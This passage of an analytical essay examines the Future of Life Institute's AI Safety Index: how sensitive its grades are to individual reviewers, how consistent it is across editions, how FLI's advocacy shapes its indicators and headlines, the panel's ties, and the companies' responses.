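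One reviewer can change a company's letter grade when its overall score is close to a boundary. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises the company's grade by a full letter, its overall score rises by 0.02. If only three grade the domain, the same change adds 0.06. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, so one reviewer's grade in one domain may have decided either company's letter grade.

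The larger gaps between companies are much less sensitive to one reviewer's grades. Each domain had at least three reviewers, so one who marked OpenAI a full letter too low in all six domains would have lowered its score by at most 0.33 points, less than the 0.38 between OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap between Google DeepMind in third place and Meta in fourth is 0.69. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, only 0.01 apart.

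### Comparing one edition with another

Using the same indicators makes editions easier to compare, but it does not guarantee consistent grading. Risk Assessment had the same six indicators in December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, Z.ai from a D+ to an F, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from a D to an F. Yet the Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the leaders had "maintained documented evaluation processes".

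Reviewers may have expected more because the models had become more dangerous, or the panel may have become stricter because its members changed. FLI could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing the average grades of the six reviewers who served in both editions, without revealing any individual reviewer's grades.

DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to take at face value. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. When the score rose in December 2025, the only progress the Future of Life Institute listed for DeepSeek was that its employees had become more outspoken about risks and that it had contributed to standards. That edition was also the first to give reviewers background on Chinese regulation and the first with Li and Zeng on the panel. These changes may explain much of the rise, but they don't explain the fall, because reviewers still received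 the background in July 2026 and Li and Zeng were still on the panel.

Changes in rank can also mislead. Hardin wrote in the headline of FLI's July 2025 press release that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI. Google DeepMind's score had risen from 1.55 to 1.76, but OpenAI's had risen much more, from 1.32 to 2.10. In the meantime, FLI had cut the number of indicators, and OpenAI had answered the survey it refused in 2024. Given the gap of 0.34, the new order was probably real, but it is hard to say how much of OpenAI's gain came from safer practices.

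Safety Frameworks offers a rare chance to compare the panel with another grader, because SaferAI supplied the July 2025 grades:

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Panel, December 2025 | Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |

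The panel ranked the companies in a similar order to SaferAI, but this is only mildly reassuring because the two assessments shared indicators and evidence. The panel was a little more generous in December 2025 and differed most from SaferAI on Google DeepMind. SaferAI had put the company level with Meta and xAI, while the panel put it almost level with Anthropic. Part of the difference reflects a real improvement, because the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation and misaligned models. The panel marked the company down again in July 2026, when a reviewer found that it had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause.

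## How independent the grades are of FLI's advocacy

FLI calls its panel independent, mainly meaning that the reviewers have no stake in the companies they grade. The panel can still depend on FLI, which convenes it and has strong views about how governments should regulate these companies. Nothing suggests that FLI tells reviewers what grades to give, but its policy aims affect what they grade, especially in Information Sharing, and have an even greater effect on how FLI presents the results.

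### What FLI campaigns for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was critical of the AI industry before the panel graded any companies. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), a page dated seven months before the index's first edition, FLI writes that companies are developing frontier AI "in an unsafe and unaccountable manner".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants binding limits on AI companies. In its 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

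In October 2025 FLI launched the Superintelligence Statement. FLI explains in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) that the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. By December 2025 the statement had more than 120,000 signatures. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the rapper will.i.am among the people FLI recruited.

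The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the index on its home page among its recent projects, next to three campaigns. One of them, Protect What's Human, is a multimillion-dollar effort to win state and federal AI safety rules in the United States. FLI also reports in its newsletter that it has opened an AI litigation hub and filed a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. It filed the brief after the July 2026 edition, so the brief cannot have affected any grade so far. But if there is a fifth edition, FLI will be compiling evidence on OpenAI after taking part in a court case against it.

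### What FLI controls

FLI does not grade, but it picks the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, gathers the evidence, and writes up the results.

Axios cautioned in July 2026 that FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. The day before the article, Russell told a UN conference that AI systems' behaviour in tests amounted to "big, flashing red warning lights". Sharing FLI's concerns is not a conflict of interest, and people who study these risks are often the best qualified to judge how companies handle them. Still, a panel with more sceptics would probably grade Existential Safety less harshly. FLI could gauge the difference by adding one or two reviewers who know the field well but doubt that AI threatens human survival.

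The choice of indicators also reflects FLI's priorities. Under Information Sharing, reviewers consider whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and what position the company takes on safety laws. A company whose leaders sincerely think the risks are exaggerated can therefore lose marks for saying so. FLI also works on military use of AI, the subject of another indicator, and has a head of military AI governance on its staff. These indicators are reasonable, but an organisation with other priorities might have chosen different ones.

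Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for FLI in July 2026, also has firm views. She told Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that "corporate self-governance is just in itself inadequate". Her view does not make her evidence wrong, and companies can check the published grading sheets for errors and omissions.

### The two indicators about FLI's own projects

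FLI's influence over the design is clearest in two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement. FLI used both indicators in December 2025 and July 2026.

The survey indicator is easier to defend because FLI publishes the answers. A company that responds has therefore shared information with the public, which the domain is supposed to measure.

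The other indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a statement from one of FLI's own campaigns. FLI tells reviewers in the grading sheet, printed in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that endorsement matters because it means "prioritizing global safety over competitive acceleration". Its description of the indicator does not mention that FLI launched the statement.

A company could care about safety and still have reasons not to sign. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *Measuring Automation and Superintelligence* reports that the policy writer Dean Ball and others criticised the statement for not explaining how a ban would work, which they thought would be difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Reviewers don't need to settle this argument to grade a company's openness. FLI already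 has an indicator for companies' positions on safety laws, so it would lose little by dropping this one.

For July 2026, FLI recorded that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. FLI found no signatories at the other five companies.

How much could this matter? If reviewers weigh all ten indicators equally, each one counts for a tenth of the domain score and a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from the lowest grade to the highest, a difference of 4.3 points, would then have these effects on a company's overall score:

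- on one indicator: 4.3 × 1/10 × 1/6 = 0.07
- on both indicators: 4.3 × 2/10 × 1/6 = 0.14

That is far too little to explain the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI, or the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta, but it is enough to change a letter grade. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 in July 2026. Its B+ for Information Sharing corresponds to a score between 3.3 and 3.7. If reviewers weighed the indicators equally and gave Anthropic nothing for the statement, removing that indicator would have raised its domain score by one-ninth, or roughly 0.4, and its overall score by at least 0.06, enough for a B-. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's overall score would have risen by about 0.05, enough for a C+.

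The real effect was probably smaller. Z.ai did best on these two indicators, since its chief executive signed the statement and it answered the survey. Yet it got a D for Information Sharing in July 2026, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which had done neither. The two-page summary of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), gives Z.ai a C- in the domain, no better than DeepSeek, which had also done neither. Either the reviewers gave these indicators little weight or Z.ai was weaker on the other eight. Still, even a little credit for them could have decided fifth place in July 2026, because Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall.

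### From reviewers' comments to headlines

FLI publishes extracts from the reviewers' comments and writes the key findings itself. In the July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute also gives a longer account of each domain, and comparing the two shows how the comments changed on their way to the front page:

| Key finding | Longer account in the same report |
|---|---|
| Reviewers argue that four companies' weaker pause pledges have "undermined safety frameworks across the board" | One reviewer wrote this about Anthropic's retreat |
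| Panelists judge the efforts of four companies on existential safety "entirely inadequate" | One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate" |
| Reviewers flagged the industry's turn to military AI | Reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic |

In each case the key finding makes the panel sound more united, or its criticism broader, than the longer account supports. The press then repeats the stronger version. Axios, for example, reported that "the panel" had said the changes undermined safety frameworks across the industry. At least one inaccuracy makes the companies look better, since FLI wrote that no company exceeded a C- in Existential Safety when the highest grade was a D+.

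FLI also seems to play a large role in the advice to companies. It gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word.

Tegmark's comments have moved further from the grades with each launch. In December 2024 he said FLI had created the index to give "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand", Hardin reported. By July 2025 he was arguing that the findings showed "the only solution is legally binding safety standards", according to Hardin. In December 2025 Cumming quoted him complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants", and he told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", an agency that would make companies convince experts a model is safe before selling it. In July 2026 he said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

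Because the panel graded companies rather than laws, its low grades show that the reviewers find current practices inadequate, but not that regulation is the only remedy. If anything, companies from more heavily regulated places have done worse. In July 2025 China had binding rules for advanced AI while the United States and Britain had none, yet the two Chinese companies were the only ones to fail. Hardin explained that the index scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The French company Mistral came last in July 2026, although FLI describes the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation.

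This doesn't mean that regulation fails, because much of it is recent and the index mostly measures other things. Tegmark may well be right about binding standards, but he needs evidence from outside the index to show it. His view has support on the panel. In the report's conclusion, the Future of Life Institute writes that reviewers want external verification because they no longer trust self-governance to make frontier AI safe.

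### The reviewers' ties to FLI, campaigns and companies

None of the eleven people who have served on the panel is among the current board members and staff listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*. Newman, who graded the first three editions, was once FLI's AI policy specialist, according to *Jessica Newman*, a profile by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. FLI left that job out of her biography in its July 2025 press release.

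A past post of this kind is a modest tie, but readers should know about it. FLI says it selected the July 2026 reviewers for their "absence of conflicts of interest". It does not define a conflict there, or say whether it has ever funded a reviewer's research. Each reviewer could disclose any such ties in a short declaration of interests, like those medical journals require from authors.

Other connections show only that reviewers share FLI's concerns. FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory of researchers who want AI to remain safe and beneficial, lists Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Li and Russell as faculty members, along with Tegmark. Krueger writes in his profile there (*David Krueger*) that the main goal of his work is to increase AI existential safety. Russell asks in his (*Stuart Russell*) how people can retain power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

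Krueger also initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the Center for AI Safety lists Li among its signatories. But as Krishan points out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Signing it is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer would be unfair to those companies. Bengio was among the first to sign FLI's Superintelligence Statement, but he had left the panel by then.

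Two reviewers also campaign on AI. Revanur's group, Encode, has mobilised thousands of young people. Krueger founded the organisation Evitable, and his 2025 biography describes outreach and advocacy as part of his work. Their campaigning matters most for the indicator on companies' positions on safety laws, because a campaigner for regulation would be grading possible allies and opponents. FLI does not disclose who graded which domain, so it is unclear whether Revanur or Krueger graded this indicator.

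There are also ties to the companies. For example, Kasirzadeh previously spent time at Google and DeepMind, and Trager has advised industry leaders. FLI board member Victoria Krakovna was a research scientist at Google DeepMind when she signed the 2023 extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. Board members do not grade, and Google DeepMind has slipped from second place to third since the first edition, so there is no visible sign of favouritism.

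### How companies have responded

Companies have said little in public about whether the grades are fair. In December 2024, TIME got no comment from any of the six graded companies. A year later, three of the eight then graded replied to Reuters (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities". OpenAI said it tests its models rigorously and shares its safety frameworks and research. xAI sent an apparently automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". None of the three disputed a specific grade.

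xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported FLI in its early days, according to another copy of the Reuters report, LexisNexis' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*. It does not seem to have helped his company. xAI has never scored above a D, and in July 2026 it failed.

Mistral made the most substantial objection. After finishing last in July 2026, it told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models like its own. Mistral publishes its model weights, so its customers can adjust the models and add the safety controls they need. The company also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is risky, and that open models help check that power because outsiders can examine them.

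Mistral has a point about at least one indicator. Under Current Harms, reviewers consider whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But openness does not explain most of Mistral's grades. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases models. It could also publish a safety framework, as it committed to do when it signed the voluntary pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Releasing open models does not rule out a better grade for Current Harms either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and both got a C-, while xAI, which Krishan describes as a closed lab, got an F.
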